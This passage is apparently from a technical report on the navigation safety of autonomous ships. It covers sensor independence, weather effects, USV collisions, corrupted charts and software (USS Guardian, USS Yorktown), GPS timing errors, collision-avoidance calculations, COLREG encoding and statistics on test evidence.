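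Comparison with an independent instrument avoids this weakness because the gap between the two readings keeps growing. On the Royal Majesty, the navigator expected GPS and Loran-C to agree to within half a mile to a mile near Bermuda. Even if the software had assumed a standard deviation of a full mile, the test statistic would have exceeded the limit of 10.8 once the gap reached 3.3 miles. At a steady drift of half a knot, that would have taken about six and a half hours, leaving the crew more than a day to correct the course.

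Independence is essential here, as some simple algebra shows. Suppose two instruments measure the same true position x. Each has its own small error, e₁ or e₂, and both have a shared error c. The difference between their readings is

(x + c + e₁) − (x + c + e₂) = e₁ − e₂.

The shared error cancels out. It could be 10 metres or 10 miles, and the two instruments would agree equally well.

If two satellite receivers share an antenna and its cable comes loose, both lose their signal. If both then fall back on dead reckoning with the same compass and speed log, they will report the same wrong position, and comparing them won't reveal the error. A fault in a shared power supply is more likely to make both receivers stop or restart together. The software can detect this, but it has nothing left to check its own prediction against.

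An error in a shared clock is harder to detect. Navigation software combines readings taken at slightly different moments, so it has to know when each one was taken. If all the ship's instruments take their time from a clock that is 10 seconds wrong, their readings will still be consistent with one another. But when the software uses a timed AIS report to calculate another ship's current position, the result will be wrong by about 100 metres if that ship is travelling at 20 knots.

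Adding a third instrument and taking a majority vote does not necessarily help. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS receiver and the autopilot's estimate would have outvoted the correct Loran-C receiver by two to one.

It is better to combine instruments that work in different ways. *Risk mitigation by design of autonomous maritime automation systems* (Dittmann and Blanke, 2022) describes such a design for GreenHopper, a 12.2-metre harbour ferry for 25 passengers. The ferry's navigation system detects objects with daylight and infrared cameras, two kinds of radar, and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It then checks these detections against the chart, the satellite position and AIS. If radar shows a breakwater 300 metres from where the chart and satellite position place it, at least one of the three is wrong. This works well in a harbour, but not in mid-ocean, where there are no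 fixed landmarks to compare with the chart.

### Fog, rain, glare and salt

The same weather can impair sensors that work in different ways. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, a 2026 review that compares seven types of shipboard sensor, classes cameras as passive because they only receive light or heat from their surroundings. Radar and lidar are active. They emit their own signals, so they work in the dark, but those signals have to travel through the weather to an object and back.

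Lidar has a short range even when undamaged. *NavEYE* (2026), which describes a system for combining ship sensors, gives lidar's usual effective range as 100 to 200 metres and notes that other ships are often several nautical miles away. A ship at 10 knots covers 200 metres in 39 seconds, which is too little time for a large vessel to avoid most obstacles. Lidar is more useful for docking and for spotting small objects nearby.

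Fog shortens that range further, although accounts of how much differ. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025), a paper on certifying autonomous ships, says that lidar remains effective in fog but also lists fog, heavy rain and snow among the conditions that can scatter or absorb its beams. Both statements may be true, depending on how thick the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility, roughly, as the distance over which a beam of light loses 95% of its strength. In fog with 200 metres' visibility, a laser pulse reflected from a boat 100 metres away travels 200 metres and loses about 95% of its strength to the fog. For a boat 200 metres away, the loss is about 99.75%. These figures assume that fog weakens the laser about as much as visible light, and they leave out losses that occur even in clear air.

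Radar works much better in fog, which is why ships depend on it when visibility is poor, but weather still affects it. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) models radar in rain of up to 100 millimetres an hour, in fog of varying density and in different sea states. Rain and fog weaken the modelled signal more over longer distances, and fog has a greater effect at higher radio frequencies. Weaker radar data can make the software's tracking of nearby ships unstable and so affect its decisions, according to the paper. The simulation is useful for testing navigation software before a voyage, but it calculates signal losses from standard formulas, so a real radar may perform better or worse in a storm.

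Rough seas can hide a small boat from radar because waves also reflect radar pulses, and the boat's echo can get lost among theirs. This is especially likely if the boat is made of fibreglass, which reflects radar poorly. Low sun can also hide a boat from a camera by filling the picture with bright reflections.

Sea spray dries on a camera lens or lidar window and leaves a film of salt that remains after the weather clears. The camera still sends pictures, but the software detects fewer boats in them, and its output can look much as it would on an empty sea. The innovation test is little help with a boat that no sensor has detected, because there is no measurement to compare with a prediction. However, software can check whether the camera detects objects that should be visible. If the camera misses three charted buoys in a row while radar detects them, something is probably wrong with the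 camera.

### Vessels without an adequate lookout

The collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other suitable means available. A vessel can fail to do this even if none of its sensors is damaged.

At about 7:12 p.m. on 10 August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat travelling at around 20 knots hit an uncrewed 16-foot research boat on Lake Erie, about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The research boat, a SeaTrac SP-48 operated by a research centre of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), was holding its position. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026), the impact threw the man at the controls of the recreational boat to the deck and caused minor injuries. It also did about $100,000 of damage to the recreational boat and destroyed the research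 boat, which was worth about $186,000.

The NTSB published its findings in October 2026 as report MIR2632. The research boat was in a mode that returned it to set points whenever it drifted outside a 150-foot radius. Schuler (2026) reported in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* that the boat could not assess nearby traffic or avoid a collision. A remote pilot working from home therefore had to act as lookout, but the pilot was monitoring the boat only passively, and its navigation cameras were off. The NTSB judged this insufficient in an area that recreational boats often used.

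The operator of the other boat, a recreational vessel, also had little chance of seeing the research boat, which showed only about a foot of hull above the water in three-foot waves and had no horn or other sound signal. According to *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026), the recreational boat had its radar mast folded down and no AIS, and its operator was not watching a chart plotter or listening to the radio. The rules did not require a boat of that size to use AIS, radar or a plotter. The Maritime Executive reported that AIS would have revealed the research boat's position, but that its fibreglass hull would probably have returned little radar echo.

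Better monitoring might have prevented the collision. At 20 knots, the recreational boat needed three minutes to cover a nautical mile, so a pilot who spotted it on live video at that distance could have tried to move the research boat out of its path. A radio warning would not have helped, because nobody on the recreational boat was listening.

The NTSB recommended that NOAA match its remote monitoring to what each vessel can do by itself, its operating mode and its location. It also asked NOAA to test whether other boaters can detect its vessels, and asked the Coast Guard to set national standards for visibility and collision avoidance. The Coast Guard had drafted a best-practice guide for such vessels in September 2020, but Swanson noted that it still had not published the guide when the NTSB's report came out.

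On Lake Erie, the vessel without a proper lookout was the smaller one, so most of the damage was to equipment. If a cargo ship failed to notice a recreational boat, the people in the boat would be at risk. A design that is tolerable for a 16-foot research boat may therefore be unacceptable on a large ship.

In a second collision, at 12:13 p.m. on 19 September 2025, the 22.4-metre Iceni Legend hit the uncrewed survey vessel X18 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe, England. Iceni Legend was carrying six people and heading to a turbine to transfer workers. X18, which was 4.58 metres long and weighed 840 kilograms, was carrying out an underwater survey. It sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck. Iceni Legend took on water through its damaged bow but returned to port without help, and nobody was injured.

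Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has finished its investigation but has not yet published the causes. Its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) records clear skies, a low sun and a swell of half a metre. The investigators considered the conditions that day, whether the vessels could see and communicate with each other, and the rules for uncrewed vessels.

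CHIRP, a confidential reporting scheme for seafarers, describes a very similar accident in *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, without naming the vessels. The crew of a boat carrying wind farm workers were reportedly heading into the sun's reflection and did not see a low uncrewed vessel, which sank immediately after the collision. CHIRP thought glare and other environmental conditions were probably the main factors, but also questioned whether the crew had kept an effective watch on radar and AIS. This may be the same collision, but the account is too brief to show what X18's sensors detected or whether anyone ashore saw Iceni Legend coming.

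## Corrupted files and wrong data

Navigation also depends on data that people prepared before the ship sailed, including charts, equipment settings and the software itself. Suppose a chart should show a depth of 5 metres over a shoal. A fault in storage or transmission can corrupt the file by flipping a single bit, which turns the 5 into a 7. If the surveyor wrote down 50 metres by mistake, the file arrives intact but the depth is wrong. If nobody has measured the depth, the chart may correctly leave it blank, but a program that expects a number may crash. A checksum or digital signature can catch the corrupted 7, but only a comparison with the actual depth can catch the surveyor's 50. The program has to check its input to handle the blank.

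### Damaged files

A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from a file and sends with it. The ship repeats the calculation and rejects the file if the results differ. The simplest checksum adds up all the values.

| What happened | Depths received (metres) | Sum sent with the file | Sum calculated on the ship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12, 5, 9, 14 | 40 | 40 | Accept |
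| A 5 became a 7 on the way | 12, 7, 9, 14 | 40 | 42 | Reject |
| Two depths changed places | 12, 9, 5, 14 | 40 | 40 | Accept, wrongly |
| The surveyor wrote 50 instead of 5 | 12, 50, 9, 14 | 85 | 85 | Accept, wrongly |

Better checksums depend on the order of the values, so they would detect the swap. With a good 32-bit checksum, random damage has about one chance in 4.3 billion of going undetected. No checksum can detect the surveyor's mistake, because the sender calculated the checksum from the wrong depth.

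A checksum doesn't repair a corrupted file, so the ship needs an undamaged copy, which its backup equipment may not have. The International Marine Contractors Association, a trade body, publishes anonymous reports about dynamic positioning (DP) systems, which hold a ship in place automatically. In one report, *Human Factor Caused a DP Undesired Event*, a control station had a bug. The repair involved stopping several stations at once, because a restarting station might otherwise have copied corrupted information from a controller that was still running.

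It is hard to find accidents at sea that investigators have traced to a damaged file. The June 2021 grounding of the New York catamaran ferry Commodore comes close, but in that case the storage itself failed. According to the NTSB's *Software Flaw Led to Grounding of New York Passenger Ferry*, the control software produced so many error messages that a touchscreen's memory card stopped working. The NTSB's *Grounding of Passenger Ferry Commodore* explains that this screen handled the commands for the port water jets and engines, so the crew lost their main means of controlling that side. A month later, the manufacturer told its customers to install a corrected version of the software.

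### USS Guardian

On 17 January 2013 the American minesweeper USS Guardian ran onto Tubbataha Reef in the Sulu Sea, about 80 miles from the Philippine island of Palawan. The ship's digital chart had put the reef 7.7 nautical miles east-south-east of its true position. The crew got off without serious injury, but the Navy had to dismantle the ship.

The chart came from a US mapping agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Nextgov's *How a Misplaced Reef on a Digital Chart Helped Destroy a Navy Minesweeper* (2013) described letters in which the agency's director explained the error. The agency had used commercial satellite images to correct older charts that contained "phantom islands", but one image was tagged with the wrong location. In 2011 the agency received survey data with the right position but corrected only one part of the chart set.

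Chartier (2013), in *Digital Nautical Chart (DNC) Discrepancies, Immediate Actions and Way Ahead*, added that the agency had not checked its products against one another. Its more detailed coastal chart misplaced the reef, but its paper chart had the reef in the right place, and its general digital chart, which covers the whole region in little detail, closely matched the paper one.

The minesweeper's planned route ran straight into the reef on the general chart but passed it safely on the coastal chart, according to Military Times' *Minesweeper's loss was preventable* (2013). Navigators usually have good reason to prefer the coastal chart, which is more detailed. Most of the people on watch did not know the charts differed. They saw flashes from the reef's lighthouse, which has a range of 15 nautical miles, but kept navigating by chart and GPS.

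Accounts differ on whether the ship's computers also warned the crew. Nextgov wrote that the watch reported no alarms, whereas U.S. Pacific Fleet's *USS Guardian Grounding Investigation Results Released* (2013) criticised the crew for disregarding alarms as well as visual and electronic cues. The investigation put most of the blame on the crew for not reconciling the charts. The crew had the information to do so, but the agency had had it for longer.

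Within a week of the accident, the agency reviewed all its digital charts. Of 3,731 chart libraries, reviewers examined 81 in detail and found seven with errors that mattered for navigation. One covered the Sulu Sea and six covered Chile, where the charts misplaced part of the coast by about 7,000 metres. The review concentrated on charts made from satellite images, so it is weaker evidence about errors from other sources, such as old surveys.

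The agency also began developing a database that would store each feature only once, so its charts could no longer contradict one another. However, a misplaced reef would then be wrong on every chart, and comparing the charts would not reveal the error.

### USS Yorktown

The US Navy used the cruiser USS Yorktown to test whether networked PCs could do some of the crew's work. On 21 September 1997, off Cape Charles, Virginia, the ship lost propulsion after a sailor entered a zero.

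The commanding officer of the Yorktown said in Route Fifty's *Navy: Calibration flaw crashed Yorktown LAN* (1998) that the ship's monitoring system did not show that a fuel valve was closed. A petty officer tried to correct the valve's calibration and typed a zero into a database, and the software then tried to divide by it. Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998) reported that this overflowed a data buffer and crashed computers across the network, including 27 control terminals.

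A simplified valve shows how an ordinary-looking number can do this. Suppose a sensor's signal is 20 when the valve is closed and rises by 80 when it opens fully. The program calculates

opening = (signal − 20) / 80.

A signal of 60 therefore means that the valve is half open. If a sailor replaces the 80 with a zero, the program will try to divide by zero and may stop if it has no instructions for that case. An input check would reject the zero, keep the old value and show the sailor the reason. The check would also need a plausible range to catch an 8 typed in place of the 80. A checksum would not catch the zero, because the program received exactly what the sailor typed.

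The system's maker, Canadian Aviation Electronics (CAE), said its newer versions had safeguards against a zero. In Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998), a former commanding officer said the project had left such safeguards out "by intention" until the wiring was complete. CAE had installed the system in eight months instead of the usual three years or so, without its normal formal testing. The Navy blamed human error, but the accident looks more like Scherer's case of a deliberate design choice with an unintended result.

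Other parts of the story remain disputed. The Navy said that the ship was without propulsion for about two hours and 45 minutes and returned to port under its own power. In Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998), Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who worked for the fleet, said that the ship needed a tow and two days of repairs. He also blamed the operating system, Windows NT. An official in the Navy's cruiser programme attributed other shutdowns to Windows NT, but the Navy and CAE denied that it had played any part in this one. Whether or not Windows NT contributed, the program accepted a number it could not use, and that entry brought down the whole network.

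For those hours nobody could drive the ship. Sailors could normally operate it from 15 places on board, but all 15 relied on the same network. To fix the problem, the crew only had to change the zero to any other number. On a ship with nobody aboard, someone ashore would have to do this through the crashed network, unless the designers had provided another way to reach the system.

Equipment makers were still finding gaps in their input checks more than 20 years later. IMCA's *Computer error caused a DP incident* (2021) describes how "non-valid" data from a menu corrupted a dynamic positioning controller. The maker could not reproduce the failure but added a check on data from that menu.

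### Faulty updates

A software update can be faulty even when it arrives undamaged. IMCA's *Software update caused loss of generators in separate redundant groups*, published in 2019, describes a supply vessel on trials in open water after an upgrade. Its electrical system had two groups of generators, separated so that a fault in one would not affect the other. During a turn, one generator disconnected unexpectedly, and a second followed a few seconds later.

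Each generator had a small computer that disconnected it if something went wrong. One of these computers, which had a defective power supply, restarted with the wrong communication settings because of a coding error in the update. It then sent data to the others at the wrong speed, which could make them restart too. Whenever one of the computers restarted, its generator disconnected. In later tests, switching the defective unit off and on disturbed the others about half the time and could disconnect any generator in either group. The ship kept its position because the sea was calm.

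The contractors had downloaded the update from the internet, assumed that the latest version was safe and left no record of installing it. The ship's earlier failure tests could not have found the error, because the update introduced it afterwards. A digital signature check would not have caught it either, because the file was exactly what the manufacturer had released. The ship's operator then found the same software on other vessels in its fleet. IMCA's main advice was to avoid unnecessary network links between the two groups, which would contain the effects of future bad updates as well as this one.

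Even an update to a refrigerator can interfere with navigation. CHIRP's *Remote Fridge Update Triggers Dead Ship While Manoeuvring* describes how a supplier ashore updated a galley refrigeration unit on a large yacht without telling the crew, who were entering a confined harbour. The update caused a jump in electrical load, and the power management system responded by shutting off other equipment. Navigation displays restarted and the engine room's monitoring screens went dark. The update would probably have been a nuisance at most if the supplier had waited until the yacht was moored.

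### The GPS error of January 2016

A ship can also receive wrong data from a satellite that is working normally. GPS has its own time, which runs without interruption, while civil time (UTC) occasionally gains a leap second to stay in step with the Earth's rotation. The satellites therefore broadcast a few numbers that let a receiver calculate the difference:

difference = leap seconds + A₀ + A₁ × (current time − reference time)

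A₀ is a small correction and A₁ is its rate of change. In January 2016, the ground software produced wrong values when operators removed the oldest satellite from service, according to a US Air Force statement in the RNT Foundation's *GPS Anomaly* (2016).

*GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, by Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, reports that A₀ was −13.7 microseconds when it should have been almost zero, and that the reference time was 625 days in the past. Over 625 days, or 54 million seconds, the broadcast rate of 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁴ adds about 0.7 microseconds to A₀, so a receiver that applied the whole formula was wrong by about 13.0 microseconds. Fifteen of the 30 satellites broadcast the bad values at some point over nearly 14 hours, and the operators learned of the problem only when users reported it.

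The 13-microsecond error caused trouble for many users of precise timing equipment, but positions stayed correct because receivers calculate them in GPS time and convert to UTC only for output. If the error had affected the signal times that a receiver uses to work out its distance from each satellite, a ship's position would have been badly wrong. Light travels almost 4 kilometres in 13 microseconds, as a physicist pointed out in iTnews' *Satellite failure caused global GPS timing anomaly*.

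The 13-microsecond error would hardly have mattered for a ship's ordinary clock either, since a ship at 20 knots moves about a tenth of a millimetre in that time. Software that treated every GPS fault as a loss of position would have discarded a correct position that night. But a correct position did not prove that the time was accurate enough for equipment that needs microsecond accuracy.

A simple plausibility check could catch the error. Each set of values is normally valid for six days, and this one had expired in May 2014, so receivers that checked the dates ignored it. Everyone on Earth could still receive at least one correct set from another satellite. Kovach and colleagues suggested accepting only reference times between the present and 72 hours ahead, though they noted that a wrong A₀ with a reasonable date would still get through. An independent source of time could also expose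 a wrong A₀. Chronos Technology (2016), a timing company, found that the expired values had no effect on eLoran, a successor to the Loran-C system that the Royal Majesty's officers neglected.

### How official charts are signed and updated

A digital signature is a checksum that also proves who sent the file. The chart's producer signs the checksum with a secret key, and the ship verifies it with a matching public key. An attacker who alters a chart can recalculate an ordinary checksum but cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key. The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which sets the standards for official charts, administers the scheme. The scheme's certificates tie each key to a known organisation (IHO, 2022).

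Official digital charts are moving from an older format, S-57, to a new one, S-101, which is part of a family of standards called S-100. The IHO's *Data Protection (S-100/S-57)* says that a scheme called S-63 protects the older charts and that the S-100 scheme is still "being implemented for testing". Both schemes are meant to prevent piracy, restrict charts to paying customers and authenticate the charts. The distributor IC-ENC already supplies S-101 charts through a live service, according to its *S-100 Services*.

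The new scheme should authenticate more of the files a ship receives. S-63 covers only charts and their updates, but PRIMAR (2019), another distributor, explained that all files sent to a ship now have to support signatures. This matters because the IHO's S-101 specification also includes catalogues that define the objects on a chart and how to display them, and an error in a catalogue could affect every chart that uses it.

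Producers issue each chart as an edition followed by numbered updates, which the ship's system applies in order. A gap in the numbers reveals a missing update, and a status report lists outdated charts. None of this would have saved the Guardian, because the agency itself had misplaced the reef and had not issued the correction for the coastal chart. A signature would only have confirmed that the chart came from the agency unaltered.

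### Reading a chart without a navigator

A crew member can look out of the window and decide that the chart is wrong, although the Guardian's crew didn't. A program won't check its chart for errors unless it is programmed to, and one that always prefers the most detailed chart would have chosen the same wrong chart as the Guardian's crew.

Software could do better by comparing the general chart, the coastal chart and the official list of lighthouses before departure. The NGA's specifications allow position errors of 250 metres on coastal charts and more than 500 metres on general ones, so a program could ignore differences of less than, say, a nautical mile and still detect one of 7.7 miles.

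At sea, a camera could check the lighthouse's charted position. If the light is 8 miles straight ahead but the chart puts it 8 miles to the left of that point, the camera would show a light ahead where the chart has none, and no light 45 degrees to the left, where the chart has one. With 4 miles to go, the difference would have grown to 63 degrees. Many reefs have no lighthouse, and comparing the measured depth with the chart may give little warning near an atoll, where the seabed rises steeply. In such places, the comparison before departure may be the only one that leaves time to change course.

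## Programming flaws

A flawed program can turn a ship the wrong way even when it has accurate charts and working sensors. Among programming flaws, Scherer was most interested in the unintended results of deliberate design choices. He also reported a concern among AI researchers that a machine may keep pursuing its programmed objective even when the results are not what its programmers wanted. Those researchers were thinking of far more capable machines, but a small US Navy boat provided a modest example in June 2025. Its autonomous mode, which required it to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, came on while another boat was towing it.

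### Four kinds of flaw

A coding error makes a program do something its author did not intend. If a programmer reverses a sign and the ship turns left when it should turn right, one sea trial will probably reveal the mistake.

A program can do what its designers specified and still fail because the specification is wrong. For example, a rule to stay 80 metres from everything is sensible for a fast boat in open water, but a boat on a tow rope cannot follow it. A boat with this flaw will pass tests that only check whether it keeps its distance, so those tests will not find the problem.

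Parts that work correctly on their own can also work badly together. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS receiver marked its data as invalid and the autopilot ignored the marker, both as their makers had intended. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is why tests of individual components give only limited evidence about a whole ship. The IMO's MASS Code calls such an event a "systemic failure". Under the Code, risk assessments should consider these hazards, random faults, and failures caused by poor work processes.

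Engineers cannot fix a flaw in a learned component by correcting a single line of code. A neural network that recognises boats in camera pictures gets its behaviour from thousands of examples. If few of them show kayaks in heavy rain, the network may miss a kayak in those conditions or label it a buoy. Engineers can add pictures and retrain the network, but the retrained network may get other pictures wrong.

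### How collision-avoidance software works

Collision-avoidance programs commonly start by calculating how soon each nearby ship will be at its closest and how far away it will be then. Both results are calculated as if neither ship will change course or speed.

Let r be the other ship's position relative to the program's own ship, and let w be the other ship's velocity minus its own. Then

time to closest approach = −(r · w) / |w|²

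distance at closest approach = |r + w × time|.

The dot product r · w is the product of the two vectors' eastward parts plus the product of their northward parts. |w|² is the square of the relative speed.

Suppose an autonomous ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship is 3 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north of it, heading west at 12 knots. Writing the eastward part first,

r = (3, 4)

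w = (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12)

r · w = 3 × (−12) + 4 × (−12) = −84

|w|² = 144 + 144 = 288

time = 84 / 288 hours = 17.5 minutes.

By then each ship has travelled 3.5 miles, and the other ship is half a mile west and half a mile north of the autonomous one. The distance between them is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 miles.

A programmer must handle two special cases. If both ships have the same course and speed, their relative speed w is zero and the program will try to divide by zero, as the Yorktown's did. If the time to closest approach is negative, the ships are already moving apart, and a program that drops the minus sign will treat a departing ship as an approaching one.

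Even a correct program needs an accurate speed for the other ship. If the software uses a speed of 12 knots but the other ship is actually making 10, the two ships will pass only 0.26 miles apart, and if it is making 9, they will collide.

| Other ship's true speed | Time to closest approach | Distance if the autonomous ship holds its course | Distance if it turns 30 degrees right at once |
|---|---|---|---|
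| 12 knots | 17.5 minutes | 0.71 miles | 1.96 miles |
| 10 knots | 19.2 minutes | 0.26 miles | 1.72 miles |
| 9 knots | 20 minutes | 0 | 1.58 miles |

The times are for a ship that holds its course. A program that acts only on distances below half a mile would do nothing here, because it would calculate 0.71 miles. An early, large turn makes the speed error much less important, because the ships then pass more than a mile and a half apart at any of the three speeds.

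To choose a new course, many programs work with velocities instead of positions. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program. It considers only ships whose time to closest approach and distance at that point are both below set limits. For each of these ships, it calculates the velocity obstacle, which is the set of all combinations of course and speed that would lead to a collision. It draws a line along one edge of this set, on the side that COLREG requires, and rules out every velocity on the wrong side of the line. It then picks the remaining velocity closest to the one the ship would have without traffic. The program handles shallow water in the same way, by covering it with circles that act as stationary obstacles, but the circles also close off some water that is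 deep enough.

Patil and colleagues allow for measurement errors by enlarging the forbidden set to cover every position and velocity the other ship might have, within limits the designer chooses. In the example, a limit of 2 knots would cover the near miss at 10 knots but not the collision at 9. A wider limit would cover both but forbid more safe courses, and in heavy traffic it might forbid all of them.

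If the constraints rule out every velocity, the program stops the ship. This includes zero speed, so stopping also breaks at least one constraint. Stopping may still be the best option, because the constraints rule out some safe velocities, but it does not make the ship safe, since other ships can run into it.

### Turning the collision regulations into code

COLREG was written for people. It requires ships to avoid collisions in ample time, pass at a safe distance and observe good seamanship, but it doesn't define such terms numerically. According to the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), this makes the rules hard both to program and to verify. People find the rules hard to follow too. The review cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which COLREG violations were the largest contributing factor.

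COLREG leaves out numbers that a program needs, so a programmer has to supply them. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses a version of the rules in which a ship that must give way has to complete its manoeuvre within a fixed time, so that the risk of collision is over within twice that time. COLREG contains neither limit, but adding them makes the rule testable. Five minutes might be more than a small ferry needs but too short for a loaded tanker, so a program could meet the limit and still endanger other ships.

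Rule 2 of the collision regulations also allows a ship to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger, but does not list the circumstances. Under Rule 17, the ship with priority, called the "stand-on" vessel, must keep its course and speed. It may act once the other ship is clearly failing to give way, and must act once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The software needs thresholds for deciding when each of these conditions is met. If it acts too early, it may turn into the path of a ship that was about to give way, and if it acts too late, there may be no room to avoid a collision.

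*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) points out that COLREG gives rules for pairs of vessels and does not explicitly cover encounters between three or more. Suppose a ship heading north is on a collision course with one ship from the right and another from the left. It must give way to the ship on its right, normally by turning right, but it must also hold its course for the ship on its left, and it can't do both. Turning right might also keep it in the path of the ship on its left for longer, because that ship is heading east.

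An experienced officer might slow down early or call the other ships by radio. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning* instead extends the rules for pairs of vessels to any number and puts avoiding a collision ahead of strict compliance. The design team's reading of Rules 2 and 17 is reasonable, but the officers on the other ships may not share it.

Under the MASS Code, an autonomous ship should have a means of following COLREG, and an avoiding action should not create another situation with intolerable risk. This rules out dodging one ship by turning into another, but the programmer still has to choose the distances.

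### What recent tests found

In *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026), two vessels met head-on ten times and on crossing courses ten times without colliding or breaking a rule. In one head-on encounter, each vessel planned half of the avoiding manoeuvre and correctly predicted that the other would do the rest. However, both vessels were running the same planning software, which made each unusually easy for the other to predict, so avoiding a fishing boat with a distracted skipper would be a harder test.

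*JaxNaviSim* (2026) tested on a much larger scale and found many more failures. The researchers ran the same trained model with two methods, FM-BC and PAR, over 7,600 simulated episodes in an anchorage. They counted one collision for each ship that the simulated vessel hit in an episode. FM-BC produced 2,069 collisions and PAR produced 94.

| Type of ship | Times such a ship was present in an episode | Hit under FM-BC | Hit under PAR |
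|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship | 80,041 | 785 (about 1 in 100) | 30 (about 1 in 2,700) |
| Tanker | 164,941 | 1,059 (about 1 in 160) | 55 (about 1 in 3,000) |
| Fishing vessel | 6,766 | 49 (about 1 in 140) | 0 |

Almost 89% of the FM-BC collisions involved anchored ships. Most of the ships present were anchored, so this percentage overstates how much harder they were to avoid. Still, an anchored ship is the simplest case for the closest-approach formula, because its velocity is nearly zero. PAR reduced collisions with anchored ships from 1,837 to 38, but collisions with moving ships only from 232 to 56.

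These rates do not apply to ships in service, because the simulation was a benchmark for comparing methods and did not establish which vessel was at fault. The comparison does show that results can depend heavily on the software around a trained model. Testing only the model, or only one way of using it, would give a poor idea of how the complete system performs.

### Two accidents off California

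On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor, California, for a US Navy test. The uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The following month, during another test, one uncrewed boat ran into another. Reuters revealed the second accident in August 2025 and reported that both resulted from a mixture of software failures and human error. Its source was one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter. The Navy and the two boatbuilders, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, declined to comment.

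Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives the best account of the first accident. The boat's engine was in neutral and its autonomous mode was off, because the software was not supposed to take over until the boat was well out to sea. An operator on the dock then mistakenly sent the boat a message that released a safety lock meant to keep it out of autonomous mode.

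Once in that mode, the boat tried to get 80 metres away from everything around it, including the support boat it was tied to. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the support boat, whose captain could not take control of the uncrewed boat. After the support boat capsized, the uncrewed boat turned and headed towards it at speed. Another captain steered between the uncrewed boat and the man in the water, and a third boat picked him up. The episode lasted three minutes, and he was not seriously injured.

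Soon afterwards, the Navy told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the boat's engine (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). It did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had produced the command. L3Harris, whose software controlled the boat, said the operator was not one of its employees.

In July, a drone boat stopped unexpectedly, and officials were trying to fix a software problem when another boat hit its starboard side. *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision Off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage in which the moving boat hits a wave at high speed, rides over the front of the stationary one and appears to continue on its course.

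| | June: support boat capsizes | July: two uncrewed boats collide |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | An operator released the safety lock by mistake | Reuters' source said it contributed, but gave no details |
| Software or design | One mistaken message could release the lock, and the keep-away rule applied even under tow | A software problem left one boat stationary |
| Still unexplained | Why the boat headed back towards the capsized support boat | Why the moving boat did not avoid the stationary one |

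The operator's mistake started the June accident but poorly explains what followed. People press wrong buttons, and the designers had let one wrong message release the only relevant lock. They seem to have accepted this, because they added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. The keep-away rule is the clearest example here of what Scherer describes as a deliberate choice with an unintended result, but it cannot explain why the boat came back, since returning brought it closer to another object.

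Less is known about the July accident. The boat that stopped had a software problem, but the more serious question is why the other boat hit it. The moving boat's software may have detected it too late or not at all, or somebody may have sent the boat on that course. Reuters' source also mentioned communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software, which other companies supplied. This may have been a failure of interaction, but the report did not give enough detail to be sure. After the collision, the Pentagon unit that had bought the technology paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

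### How many hours of testing are enough

Engineers can fix the faults that tests reveal, but a run of tests without any faults is surprisingly weak evidence. If a program fails at random at an average rate of λ times an hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / n.

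If a program runs for n hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that a program fails less than once in 100,000 hours, its developers need 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years of continuous sailing for one ship. If the program fails once during the trial, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the trial must last about 54 years.

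Even that target may be too modest. A fleet of 1,000 ships that each sail 6,000 hours a year would still have about 60 failures a year, although most might be harmless.

Ten ships could collect the 300,000 hours in three and a half years, but all ten would have any flaw in the program. The calculation is also valid only if the program and the conditions stay the same. Strictly speaking, a software update restarts the count, and decades of sailing in the open Pacific would provide little evidence of how the program handles a crowded strait.

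*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning* reports 20 encounters without a collision, but the true collision rate could still be as high as 14%. Getting that upper limit below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a collision, and they would have to resemble those that ships face at sea.

### Simulation, proof and hazard analysis

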